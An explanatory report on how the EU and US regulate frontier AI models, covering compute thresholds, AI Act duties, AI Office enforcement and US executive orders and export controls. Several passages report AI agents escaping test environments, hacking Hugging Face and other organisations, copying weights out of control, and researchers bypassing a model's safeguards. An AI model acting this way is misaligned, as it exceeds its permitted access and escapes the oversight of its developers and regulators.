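# How countries regulate frontier AI, and what government AI evaluation institutes do

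## What are governments trying to regulate, and what tools do they have?

Frontier AI regulation consists of the laws, executive orders, codes and government testing programmes for the most capable AI models and the companies that develop them, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Most of it dates from 2023 or later. In 2023, the G7 countries agreed on a voluntary code of conduct for developers, and the Biden administration ordered companies to report the training of very large models to the US government. President Trump revoked that order in 2025. The European Union's AI Act came into force in August 2024, and California passed its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) in 2025.

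Governments worry mainly about large-scale harm, such as a model helping someone prepare a cyberattack or a biological weapon. *Trust but Verify* (Singer et al., 2026) notes that models have already found and exploited previously unknown software flaws and gained unauthorised access to outside databases. It also notes that governments may lock in poor rules if they legislate early, but may leave the public exposed if they wait.

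*Setting the standards for AI* (Mulrenan, 2026) compares three approaches to regulation: the EU has a single statute for the whole technology, Britain has each sector's regulator apply a common set of principles, and China has separate regulations for particular uses, such as generative AI. The United States combines state laws with a federal review that is formally voluntary. Several governments also run evaluation institutes, which are public bodies that test advanced models.

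### Models and the products built on them

The AI Act defines a general-purpose AI model as one that can do many different tasks and that companies can build into many products, but the definition sets no numerical threshold. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a model normally qualifies if its training took more than 10^23 arithmetic operations and it can generate text or speech, or produce images or video from a text prompt. A model that can only transcribe speech, for example, does not qualify even at 10^24 operations, because its range of tasks is too narrow.

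A model is distinct from the product built on it. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, use "model" for the source code and the weights (the numbers a model learns in training), and "system" for everything around them, such as the interface and the connections to other software. Suppose a bank builds a customer-service assistant on a model it rents from a developer. The developer chose the training data, holds the weights and can test the model before anyone else has access to it. The bank can add instructions and filters, and the customer types questions. A duty to document the training, test for dangerous capabilities or protect the weights from theft therefore has to fall on the developer, because neither the bank nor its customer could carry it out. Such a duty also covers every other product that runs on the same model.

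EU law follows this division. The developer has the duties that apply to the model, and the bank has any duties that apply to the system. A developer that puts its own model into its own chatbot has both. If another company retrains a model using more than a third of the compute that went into the original, the European Commission treats that company as the provider of a new model.

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, but legal definitions vary. California's definition covers any foundation model (its term for a broad, reusable model) trained with more than 10^26 operations, according to Regulatory Oversight's *California Charts the Frontier with First Law Setting Reporting and Compliance Requirements* (2025). A Michigan bill uses spending rather than compute. It would cover any developer that spent at least $100 million over the previous year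 and has a model that cost at least $5 million, according to the Reason Foundation's *California's AI law works by staying narrow*. The US executive order of June 2026 defines a "covered frontier model" as one that passes a classified benchmark of cyber capability, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*.

### Training compute

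Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations that go into training a model. The usual unit is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, which is a single step such as one addition or one multiplication. It measures an amount of work and not the speed of a computer. For a standard large language model the Commission gives a simple approximation:

C ≈ 6 × P × D

Here C is the training compute, P is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) and D is the number of tokens (words or fragments of words) in the training data. The formula includes a 6 because, for each token, the computer performs about two operations per parameter to make a prediction and about four more to work out how to change that parameter.

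Take a model with 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens of training data:

6 × (4 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP

The result is above the AI Act's threshold of 10^25 FLOP and below California's threshold of 10^26. A model of the same size would need about 42 trillion training tokens to reach 10^26. Data matters as much as size in this calculation. One of the Commission's examples is a model with 3.8 billion parameters trained on 3.3 trillion tokens, which comes to 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP. Another has only 600 million parameters but was trained on 36 trillion tokens, which comes to 1.3 × 10^23.

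The formula holds for "dense" models, which use all their parameters on every token. A developer can also estimate compute from the hardware by multiplying the number of chips, the time they ran, their peak speed and the share of that speed they achieved. Under the Commission's assumptions about Nvidia's H100 chip, training the 400-billion-parameter model would take about 20 million chip-hours, or 10,000 chips running for twelve weeks. The Commission accepts either method if the developer believes the estimate is accurate to within 30%, a margin that would not move this model across either threshold.

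### The case for and against compute thresholds

The main argument for compute is that a developer knows the figure early. Legislators care about capability, but Belfield (2024) observes in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* that people often learn what a model can do only after it has been trained or even released. A developer can estimate compute from the plan for a training run and calculate it before the model goes on sale. Heim and Koessler add several practical advantages. More compute tends to produce a more capable model, so a developer cannot easily cut the figure without making the model worse. The cloud companies that rent out chips can confirm how much compute a customer used without seeing the model's design. Training runs that use more compute also cost more, which keeps small firms out of scope. In 2024, Heim and Koessler put the computing bill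 at roughly $7 million for a run of 10^25 operations and $70 million for one of 10^26.

However, compute is only an indirect measure of risk. It correlates with how well a model predicts its training data, which correlates with capability, which correlates with risk, and Heim and Koessler concede that none of these links is tight. Better algorithms weaken them further by letting developers get the same capability from fewer operations. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) gave the example of DeepSeek, a Chinese developer whose latest models at the time fell below California's threshold, although tests by the US government's evaluation centre indicated that they were far more vulnerable than comparable American models to hijacking and to prompts that bypass their safeguards. Updating the threshold is also difficult. More efficient algorithms are a reason to lower it, but cheaper chips are a reason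 to raise it, because they bring more small developers over it.

A newer objection to training-compute thresholds is that they don't count inference compute, the compute used to run a model. Many current models perform better when they use more of it, for instance by reasoning at length or by generating many answers and choosing one. Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, gives a rule of thumb that a tenfold increase in inference compute is worth about a fivefold (10^0.7) increase in training compute. By that rule, a model trained with 10^24 FLOP and given 10,000 times the usual inference compute might perform like one trained with about 600 times as much compute, or nearly 10^27 FLOP. Its actual training compute would still be below both the European and Californian thresholds.

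The rule is rough. Ord notes that many methods of using extra inference compute stop helping beyond some point, and that the gains are largest on tasks with checkable answers, such as mathematics and programming. Users also pay for the extra compute each time. Legislators cannot simply add inference compute to the threshold, because the total would then depend on how people use the model, not just on the model itself. The Commission's method of counting has a related gap. It includes fine-tuning and the generation of private synthetic data, but leaves out the compute that went into a larger "parent" model from which a smaller one learns. A small model can therefore have much of the larger model's ability but a much lower compute count.

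Heim and Koessler defend the threshold only as an initial filter. Crossing it triggers notification and testing, and the test results then determine which safeguards a model needs. Ansari (2026), though more critical of thresholds, reaches a similar view in *Beyond Training*. He finds that neither the AI Act nor the revoked US order attached any duty to inference compute, and he concludes that thresholds are useful for screening but insufficient alone. This seems right, although missing a dangerous model is a more serious error than flagging a harmless one. A developer whose harmless model is flagged has to do some paperwork, whereas a dangerous model below the threshold may reach the public before any regulator has heard of it. Lawmakers have made some provision for this. The Commission can designate a model that falls below the EU threshold, and a Californian state agency must report each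 year from 2027 on whether the state's definitions still fit.

Governments can instead test capability directly, as the US federal benchmark does. This comes closer to measuring the danger, but it can only be done once a model exists, and a developer cannot tell whether its model is covered if the benchmark is secret. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, lists which models the federal framework covers as an open question, because the administration had not published this information.

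### Evaluations, safety frameworks, incident reports and audits

Governments mostly use four tools to regulate the models their rules cover. One is the evaluation, a test of what a model can do and how well its safeguards hold. A pre-deployment evaluation takes place before the developer releases the model. Another is the safety framework, a developer's written policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it does when a model has them. In California, the framework must also cover how the developer secures unreleased weights and reviews risks before using a model extensively inside the company, according to Inside Global Tech's *California Governor Signs Landmark AI Safety Legislation* (2025). CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* says that American state bills are converging on a duty to publish and implement such frameworks.

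An incident report notifies an authority that something has gone seriously wrong with a model. Besides injury and damage, the Commission's interpretation includes major security breaches, such as the theft of a model's weights or a model copying its own weights out of the developer's control. In an external audit, an independent party examines whether a developer does what the law or its own framework requires, whereas an evaluation tests the model itself. Audit requirements have been harder to pass into law. According to an analysis by the California State Assembly, a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030 was dropped from SB 53 to meet objections to the bill.

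Without some outside check, a safety framework is only the developer's own description of its practices. Singer and colleagues describe the Californian approach as "trust but verify". Companies, which hold most of the expertise, design their own safeguards and disclose the evidence for them, and public bodies get the means to test the companies' claims.

### From voluntary commitment to binding rule

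A voluntary commitment is a promise that no authority can directly enforce. Examples include the G7 code of conduct and the agreements under which five American developers let the Commerce Department's testing centre examine models before release. Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models* reported these agreements in May 2026.

An EU code of practice is more closely tied to the law. Developers may sign and follow it to show that they meet duties the AI Act already imposes. Meta declined to sign, as PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice* reported in July 2025. That was lawful, but Meta still had to meet the same duties and prove compliance another way.

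Under de facto licensing, developers wait for government clearance even though no law requires it. The term entered the American debate through the June 2026 order, which provides for a government review of up to 30 days before a covered model goes to outside partners. The order rules out any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement", as quoted in Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026). In the same month, the Commerce Department used its export-control powers to bar foreign nationals from Anthropic's new model, Fable 5. According to Mondaq's *License To Model*, the department gave the company 90 minutes to comply, and Anthropic disabled access to the most powerful version. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, calls the resulting system voluntary "in name only". The right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation's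 *What Should Be Done* (2026) reaches much the same conclusion and adds that OpenAI appeared to be limiting its GPT-5.6 model to a few American companies at the government's request.

A binding rule is a legal duty that an authority can enforce by punishing or correcting breaches. Under the EU's AI Act, the European Commission can demand information, evaluate a model, order its recall, and fine a developer up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

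Whether a measure is voluntary or legally binding is a poor guide to how much pressure it puts on a company. American developers can legally decline the federal review, but the government that offers it also holds export controls, which are binding, and has shown that it will use them at very short notice. The EU's duties for general-purpose models applied from 2 August 2025, but the Commission had no power to enforce them, including through fines, until 2 August 2026. A voluntary commitment can also acquire legal weight after a company makes it. WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026), a law firm's note to clients, advises companies to check voluntary commitments against what they tell Congress, regulators and state attorneys general.

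The label on a regime therefore settles little, and it is more useful to put four questions to each country:

- Who is covered? The line may depend on compute, spending, capability or the kind of service, and it may be public or secret.
- What must they do? The duties range from publishing a document to handing over a model for testing before release.
- Who checks? It may be a regulator with powers of inspection, an evaluation institute that works by agreement, an independent auditor, or only the developer itself.
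- What follows a breach? The answer may be a fine, a recall or the loss of a market, or it may be nothing that the law provides for.

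## What does the EU AI Act require of general-purpose models?

The AI Act (Regulation 2024/1689) has two tiers of duties for general-purpose models. Every provider must document its model, have a policy for complying with EU copyright law and publish a summary of the training data. Providers of the most capable models, those with "systemic risk", must also test them, reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and guard the models against theft. The European Commission's AI Office supervises both tiers.

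A provider is a company or other body that develops a model, or pays someone else to develop it, and places it on the EU market. Providers can be based anywhere, but those outside the EU normally have to appoint a representative inside it. According to the European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024), placing a model on the market means first supplying it there for distribution or use in the course of business, even free of charge. A developer that offers its model only as part of a chatbot for European customers is therefore also a provider. Models without systemic risk are exempt if a company uses them only for inessential internal processes and they do not affect people's rights.

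### Duties for every model

The European Commission's *Article 53* gives the current text of the duties that apply to all general-purpose models. A provider must:

- keep technical documentation on how it trained and tested the model, including the evaluation results, and hand it to the AI Office or a national authority on request;
- give companies that build products on the model enough information to understand its abilities and limits and to meet their own duties under the Act;
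- have a policy for complying with EU copyright law;
- publish a sufficiently detailed summary of the training content, using the AI Office's template.

Only the summary of training content has to be public. The technical documentation is for regulators, and the product information is for companies that build products on the model, such as a bank building an assistant.

The copyright policy must cover opt-outs in particular. EU law generally lets companies copy works they can lawfully access in order to mine them for data, unless the rights holder has reserved that use. A newspaper can reserve it with a machine-readable notice on its website. The provider must then have a way to recognise the notice and leave the articles out.

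Open-source models are exempt from the two documentation duties because outsiders can examine the models directly. To qualify, the provider must release the model under a licence that lets anyone access, use, modify and distribute it, and must publish the weights, the architecture and information on how to use the model. Outsiders still cannot see the training data, so open-source providers still need a copyright policy and a public training summary. The exemption does not apply to models with systemic risk.

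### Extra duties for models with systemic risk

In the definition reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Article 55*, systemic risk is a risk specific to the "high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models, meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The risk must have a significant effect on the EU market, either because the model reaches so many people or because it could harm health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. It must also be able to spread at scale.

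Under Article 51, a model is presumed to have high-impact capabilities if its training used more than 10^25 FLOP. Article 52 requires the provider to notify the Commission within two weeks of passing that threshold or learning that it will, so the two weeks may begin before training ends.

*Obligations on GPAI providers*, a guide by the law firm Taylor Wessing, explains that a provider can challenge the presumption by arguing that its model's particular characteristics mean it poses no systemic risk. The Commission decides whether to accept the argument, and it must publish and update a list of the models in the systemic-risk tier. It can also designate a model below the threshold, using criteria such as the number of users. According to European Commission guidance on AI agents, a model's autonomy or its use of tools can be decisive.

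Article 55 then adds four duties:

- **Evaluation.** The provider must test the model by state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make it misbehave.
- **Risk mitigation.** It must assess and reduce systemic risks at EU level. As Prighter's *Chapter 5 (Art. 51 — 56)* quotes the text, these include risks that stem from a model's development as well as from its sale or use.
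- **Incident reporting.** It must track serious incidents and report them to the AI Office without undue delay, along with possible corrective measures.
- **Cybersecurity.** It must adequately protect the model and the physical infrastructure it runs on.

A provider must assess a model's risks and be able to justify the assessment, but it does not need a licence or the Commission's approval to release the model.

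### Deadlines and the 2026 Omnibus

The duties applied to new models from 2 August 2025, and the Commission could enforce them from a year later. Providers of models already on the market before then have until 2 August 2027 to comply. *EU publishes General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (Hill, 2025) also puts enforcement for existing models two years after the start date. Leading developers replace their models every few months, so the longer deadline mostly helps those whose older models remain in use.

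In July 2026 the EU amended the Act with the Digital Omnibus on AI, a law that mainly delayed the duties for high-risk systems (AI products in sensitive areas). The duties for uses such as hiring and credit scoring now start on 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026. Those for AI in products already covered by EU safety law, such as machinery and medical devices, start on 2 August 2028 instead of 2 August 2027.

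The Omnibus did not delay the duties on models. The Commission's consolidated text, which marks additions and amendments, shows none in Article 53. A bank that uses AI to score loan applicants has until December 2027 to meet the high-risk rules, but the developer of the underlying model must already meet the rules for models.

Since 2 December 2026, the amended Act has also banned AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or intimate images of people without their consent (The Brussels Times, *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback*, 2026). Breaches can cost a company up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover. The ban applies to systems rather than models, and national authorities share its enforcement with the AI Office.

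### The code of practice

Articles 53 and 55 are brief and leave out many details, such as how many tests are enough or how well a provider must protect a model's weights. The code of practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published on 10 July 2025, supplies more detail. It has three chapters (European Commission, *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, 2025). The transparency chapter contains a form for documenting a model, and the copyright chapter sets out what a copyright policy should contain. Both are for all providers. The safety and security chapter is for the few companies whose models have systemic risk.

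The safety and security chapter takes a provider through the following steps:

1. It writes a safety framework, which must state what level of systemic risk it will accept. It gives the framework to the AI Office and keeps it up to date.
2. It identifies the risks of the particular model. It must always consider four: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; loss of human control over the model; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation of people. It must also look for others, including risks to fundamental rights.
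3. It analyses each risk by testing the model, working out how harm could come about and estimating how likely and how severe that harm would be.
4. It compares the results with the limits in its framework, leaving a margin for error. If a risk is too high, it must reduce the risk before going ahead.
5. It puts safeguards in place. Some affect the model's behaviour, such as training it to refuse dangerous requests, and others protect the weights from thieves and from disloyal staff.
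6. It sends the AI Office a model report, which sets out the test results and the reasons for considering the model safe enough to release.
7. It monitors the model after release, reports serious incidents and revises the report if the risks change.

The code also sets deadlines for a first incident report. After learning of an incident, a provider has two days to report a serious disruption to critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten days for a death, and fifteen days for other serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment.

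Article 55 of the Act requires evaluation but does not say that an outsider must do it. The code goes further and calls for independent external evaluators, with exceptions such as when a model is similar to one that a provider has already shown to be safe. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, has nonetheless described external testing as an obligation under the Act itself, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). A provider that has not signed the code could dispute her description.

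By September 2026, 21 companies had signed the whole code, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and IBM from the United States, and Mistral AI and Aleph Alpha from Europe. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, so it has to show in some other way that it meets the transparency and copyright duties. Meta refused to sign. The Chinese developers Alibaba, Baidu and DeepSeek are not on the Commission's list of signatories either.

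Signing the code mainly changes how a company proves compliance. A signatory can show that it follows the code, which the Commission and the member states' AI Board have accepted as adequate. A company that does not sign must show "alternative adequate means of compliance" for the Commission to assess. The Commission must also consider commitments made under the code when it sets a fine.

Signing the code does not give a provider immunity, however, and a company that signs it and then ignores it has little protection. Under Article 53, only compliance with a European harmonised standard creates a legal presumption that the provider meets its duties, and the code is a stopgap until such a standard exists.

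### The AI Office's powers

The Commission's mildest power, under Article 91, is to request the documentation a provider must keep and any other information needed to check compliance. If the information is insufficient, or if the Commission suspects a systemic risk, it can evaluate the model under Article 92.

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) sets out the practical rules for evaluations. The Commission can require access to the weights, the source code and the computers that host the model, up to the full access that the provider's own staff have. It can also make the provider switch off logging that would reveal what the evaluators were doing. Otherwise, the provider could learn the test questions and prepare the model for them.

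Outside experts may test models for the Commission, which must take into account any contracts they have had with AI providers during at least the previous twelve months. This protects the experts' independence but may make suitable experts harder to find, because firms that have tested frontier models often did so for the developers.

Under Article 93, the Commission can order a provider to comply with its duties, to reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. It may first hold talks with the provider, and it can make any commitments the provider offers in them legally binding. In urgent cases, if there is a risk of serious damage and initial evidence of a breach, it can act before opening formal proceedings and can keep a model off the market. These orders would be less effective against an open-source model, because anyone who had already downloaded the weights would still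 have them.

Under Article 101, the Commission can fine a provider that breaches the Act intentionally or negligently. It can also fine one that gives false or incomplete answers, withholds access for an evaluation or disobeys a corrective order. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €20 billion could therefore be fined up to €600 million. The €15 million limit applies only to companies with a turnover below €500 million.

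Before fining a provider, the Commission must send it preliminary findings, allow at least 21 days for a written reply and give it access to the file. The Commission has five years from the breach to impose a fine. Each formal step, including a request for information, restarts the five years, up to a total of ten, and time spent in court does not count.

### Enforcement up to December 2026

By early December 2026, the Commission had sent several rounds of information requests under the rules for general-purpose models. It had announced no fines, corrective orders or formal proceedings.

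Two incidents from the summer of 2026 have dominated its work. An OpenAI agent escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. An Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three organisations during testing. Foo reported in *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* that the Commission was already talking to both companies on 31 July, two days before its powers began.

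The AI Office's first formal requests for information followed in August. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates them to 24 August, and Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* to 29 August. Mätzler's date is probably more reliable because his firm represents providers before the AI Office. The requests went to more than 30 companies that had neither published a summary of their training data nor taken part in informal talks with the AI Office. These companies had to supply the summary and explain how they comply with copyright law.

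The Commission also questioned developers of some of the most advanced models about security, external evaluation and monitoring after release. It did not name them. Virkkunen said the Commission had not questioned every provider because it had already been in close contact with some, according to Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026).

In October, Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the Commission was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over the hacks. According to the summary of that report in Constantin's *AI must remain under human direction* (2026), both companies had volunteered documents, but the AI Office found them insufficient and sent formal requests.

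Virkkunen told journalists in Lisbon that the Commission had sent the two companies further questions on Friday 6 November. It asked how many incidents there had been, which models were involved and whether any had taken place in Europe. She said that the companies had reported incidents as the Act requires, but that the Commission still lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press. In her view, the companies do not always know what their agents are doing. This seriously weakens any system of incident reports, because a company cannot report an incident it has not noticed.

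The Commission received the replies on 24 November, according to KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic après les piratages*. In early December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* cited unnamed sources who expected formal proceedings against both companies that month or in January. A Commission spokesperson confirmed only that the Commission had sent requests for information and was assessing the replies.

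Any case will have to overcome the Act's exemption for research, testing and development that take place before a model goes on the market. Constantin reports that some lawyers believe this exemption puts the incidents outside the Act. Bloomberg's sources suggest that the Commission could treat them as a failure to assess risk during internal research. Article 55 supports that reading, because it expressly mentions risks that stem from development. The Commission's argument looks strongest for a model that was already on the EU market when the incident happened, and weakest for one that its developer never released.

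### Criticism of the AI Office and the code

Critics doubt that the AI Office has enough people for the job. Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office* reported that only 40 of the Office's 140 staff worked on AI safety. It also reported that Virkkunen, when asked about the Office's technical capacity, replied that the EU's cybersecurity agency was also helping and that companies would have to provide information and access once the full powers took effect. McNeil's (2026) *Brussels responds to explosion of AI risks with a new team* reported that the Commission announced another 38 people for the AI Office in July 2026.

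The Commission also takes advice from a Scientific Panel of 60 independent experts, who can alert the AI Office to systemic risks and advise on how to test models. According to the European Commission's *AI Scientific Panel*, the panel held a special meeting on 9 October about incidents in which developers lost control of models. It has also appointed Alessandro Abate, an Oxford computer scientist, as lead scientific adviser.

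These answers are reasonable but do not fully meet the objection. Most panel members have academic jobs and serve as advisers, not full-time investigators. Bertuzzi (2026) points out in *EU rules on AI models become enforceable* that the Commission must compete with private companies for scarce AI specialists. Sending questions to more than 30 companies also takes less technical skill than testing a frontier model, and the Commission has not yet announced an evaluation under Article 92.

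Industry mainly complains that the code adds paperwork and slows innovation. Meta refused to sign it, arguing that it also created legal uncertainty and went well beyond the Act. When the code was published, before Meta announced its decision, Virkkunen said that companies and other interested parties had helped to design it and that it suited their needs, according to IAPP's *European Commission receives final version of general-purpose AI code of practice*. The Commission also says that signing is voluntary and reduces the administrative burden. Meta has a point about external testing, which the Act does not explicitly require. However, the Act's wording is so general that a company without the code has less certainty about what the Commission will accept.

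Others worry that enforcement will be too narrow. Laura Lazaro Cabrera of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil liberties group, told Bertuzzi that the Commission should not spend all its resources on cyberattacks and loss of control while neglecting fundamental rights. The code gives some grounds for this concern, since discrimination and privacy are not among the four risks that every provider of a systemic-risk model must consider. The Commission says in *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) that threats to fundamental rights are among the systemic risks that providers must address. Its August requests covered copyright and training data as well as security, but none of the questions made public so far concerned discrimination or privacy.

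## How does the US federal government oversee frontier models without a statute?

Congress has passed no law on frontier models. The federal government oversees them through export controls, a voluntary accord that six companies signed in September 2026, and an executive order that invites developers to submit models for review. An executive order is a president's instruction to federal agencies. It can impose duties on private companies only if a statute already gives the president that power, and a later president can revoke it.

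### From Biden's order to Trump's

President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023. It used the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law that lets the president direct private industry for national defence, to make developers report the training of very large models and share their safety test results. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), federal policy has since moved away from AI safety, such as aligning models with human values, and towards security, such as protecting models from cyberattacks.

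The government tested some models under agreements with their developers. OpenAI and Anthropic had agreed to give the National Institute of Standards and Technology, part of the Commerce Department, access to major new models before and after release. However, these agreements did not cover other frontier developers or provide for public reporting of the tests.

The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) traces Executive Order 14409 to April 2026, when Anthropic announced that its Mythos model had advanced hacking abilities. The White House had a draft ready in late May and invited AI executives to the signing. It cancelled the event after overnight pressure from Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, according to Lennett's *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (2026). Trump said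 he did not want a "blocker" to get in the way of the American lead over China. He signed a nearly identical text on 2 June. The main change was a shorter government review period, down from 90 days to 30.

### The order of June 2026

The order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), gave several agencies 60 days to develop a classified benchmark and a voluntary framework for reviewing models. The Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) lead the work.

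The director of the NSA, an intelligence agency within the Defense Department, decides which models count as covered frontier models after consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser and the director of CISA. The decision is based only on cyber capabilities, so a model that could help someone make a biological weapon but was poor at hacking would not be covered.

Under the framework, a developer can ask the government whether a model still in development is covered. If it is, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before the model's planned release to "other trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure. The developer and the government choose those partners together.

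The 30 days therefore count back from the release to partners, which may come well before the public release. If a developer plans to give a covered model to some banks and power companies on 1 March and to the public on 1 April, government testers could have it from 30 January, two months before the public. The order requires protections for confidentiality and intellectual property during this access.

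Participation is voluntary, and section 3(c) of the order rules out mandatory licensing. Just Security, a law and policy journal, argues that the administration could not lawfully have gone further, because mandatory licensing would need a basis in statute, the order cites none, and the courts would quickly stop any attempt to impose it without one. NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* is more favourable, arguing that a government benchmark for dangerous capabilities is just what a workable mandatory regime would need, even though the order rules out such a regime.

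The administration presented the order as a balance between security and growth. Liz Huston, a White House spokeswoman, called it a "common-sense approach of collaborating with industry", according to IAPP's *Unpacking the White House executive order on frontier AI cybersecurity*. The order rejects "overly burdensome regulation" but accepts that advanced models raise new national security questions. It also sets up a clearinghouse for agencies and companies to coordinate finding software flaws and distributing patches, and directs the attorney general to prioritize prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers.

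The Congressional Research Service points out several weaknesses. Major developers may decline to take part, the criteria for covered models may be too narrow, and the review may be too short to find the risks. The order provides no new funding, and a government store of sensitive details about frontier models could attract attackers.

### The suspension of Fable 5

On 12 June, ten days after Trump signed the executive order, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security issued an export-control order against Anthropic. It barred foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, from using Fable 5 and its more restricted counterpart, Mythos 5. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone that evening, according to the Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* (2026). Anthropic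 restored global access to Fable 5 on 1 July.

The government was therefore directly responsible for the suspension, but it acted under export-control law, not the June order, whose review framework did not yet exist. The bureau acted after reports that Amazon researchers had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got it to perform cybersecurity tasks it should have refused. Anthropic replied that other models on the market could already perform the same tasks and that defenders did them routinely. More than a hundred cybersecurity leaders agreed in an open letter. An unnamed White House official told Politico that the administration had spent hours pleading with Anthropic to cooperate and had turned to export controls only as "a last resort".

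It is hard to judge who was right, because the government did not publicly identify a specific threat. It also privately negotiated the terms for lifting the controls. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, wrote that Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks, report malicious activity and coordinate with the government on future models. Mythos 5 remained restricted to approved American organisations.

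The Atlantic Council also considers export controls the wrong tool. They normally target a defined use, such as developing a weapon, but the bureau did not tie its order to a prohibited use and barred an entire class of users from a commercial service.

OpenAI was the next company to change its plans. On 26 June it released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. Sam Altman, its chief executive, wrote that the company had planned an open launch and had limited it at the government's request. According to RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026), OpenAI said it did not believe such a process "should become the long-term default" but saw cooperating as the best route to wider access. On 8 July, Axios reported that the administration had given OpenAI "the green light" for a broad launch.

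### The unpublished framework

The administration finished the review framework by early August but did not publish it. It was still secret on 13 October, when Conner listed unanswered questions about it, including who has access to it and whether it stops developers from sharing models with foreign governments.

CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reports that neither the government nor the companies have to publish the results of a review, or even disclose that one took place. Altman volunteered that OpenAI had submitted its Astra model and called the process "productive". The Center for Democracy & Technology has asked the White House to release the framework, and several senators have written to the administration to ask for information about it.

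The Center for American Progress describes a system of de facto licensing in which the administration decides what standards a model must meet, who gets early access and when the public can use it. No single step is a licence, but each developer knows what happened to Anthropic. The Foundation for American Innovation had predicted de facto licensing when Trump signed the order, before the Fable 5 suspension.

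GPT-5.6 is the best evidence for this argument. OpenAI narrowed its planned launch at the government's request and widened it once the government agreed. Astra is less clear, since Altman praised the review and outsiders don't know whether it changed anything. OpenAI could legally have refused in both cases, but a company that refused would risk an export-control order like the one against Anthropic. It could challenge the order in court, but it would lose revenue while it waited. Anthropic settled the matter by negotiation.

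A formal licence would in some ways be easier on developers, because it would normally come with published criteria, a deadline for the decision and a right of appeal. The current arrangement offers none of these in public.

### Objections to the review

Critics object most to the secrecy. The Atlantic Council accepts that some technical details of the benchmark may need to stay classified, but argues that companies cannot plan around a standard they cannot see. The public also cannot tell whether the government acted on good evidence.

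Secrecy is also likely to favour established companies. The order lets agencies share their assessments with developers "as appropriate", so a company that already works with the government can learn how its models score, but a newcomer cannot look up the standard. Trusted partners also gain an advantage because they can use the newest models before their competitors. The Center for American Progress warns that a president could approve one party's national committee as a partner and not the other's, or hold back one company's model while clearing a model from a rival his family had invested in.

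Others worry about what the government might ask for in return for clearance. The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank, argues that an administration with the power to block a developer's revenue can extract concessions, which could eventually include limits on speech. On the day Trump signed the order, Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute raised a similar concern about content. The government has already obtained some concessions, including Anthropic's promise to coordinate on future models, which was part of the settlement that brought Fable 5 back.

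Other critics consider the review too weak. Senator Bernie Sanders said the order "does almost nothing to protect Americans". The Center for American Progress concedes that a president may sometimes need to restrict a dangerous model and that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate. It wants Congress to grant a temporary power to restrict such models, subject to mandatory disclosure and court review.

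The Atlantic Council's more detailed proposal would have CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre (since renamed CAISSI), review models. The Bureau of Industry and Security could restrict a model only after a written finding by the centre. An order suspending public access would require written evidence of broad, ongoing harm. Congressional committees would receive the evidence within 48 hours, and the order would expire after 30 days unless new evidence justified renewing it. The Atlantic Council recognises that companies may stop sharing information with the centre if what they share can lead to a ban, so it recommends that the thresholds for review not depend on what companies volunteer.

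### The White House Accord and the Super Intelligence Force

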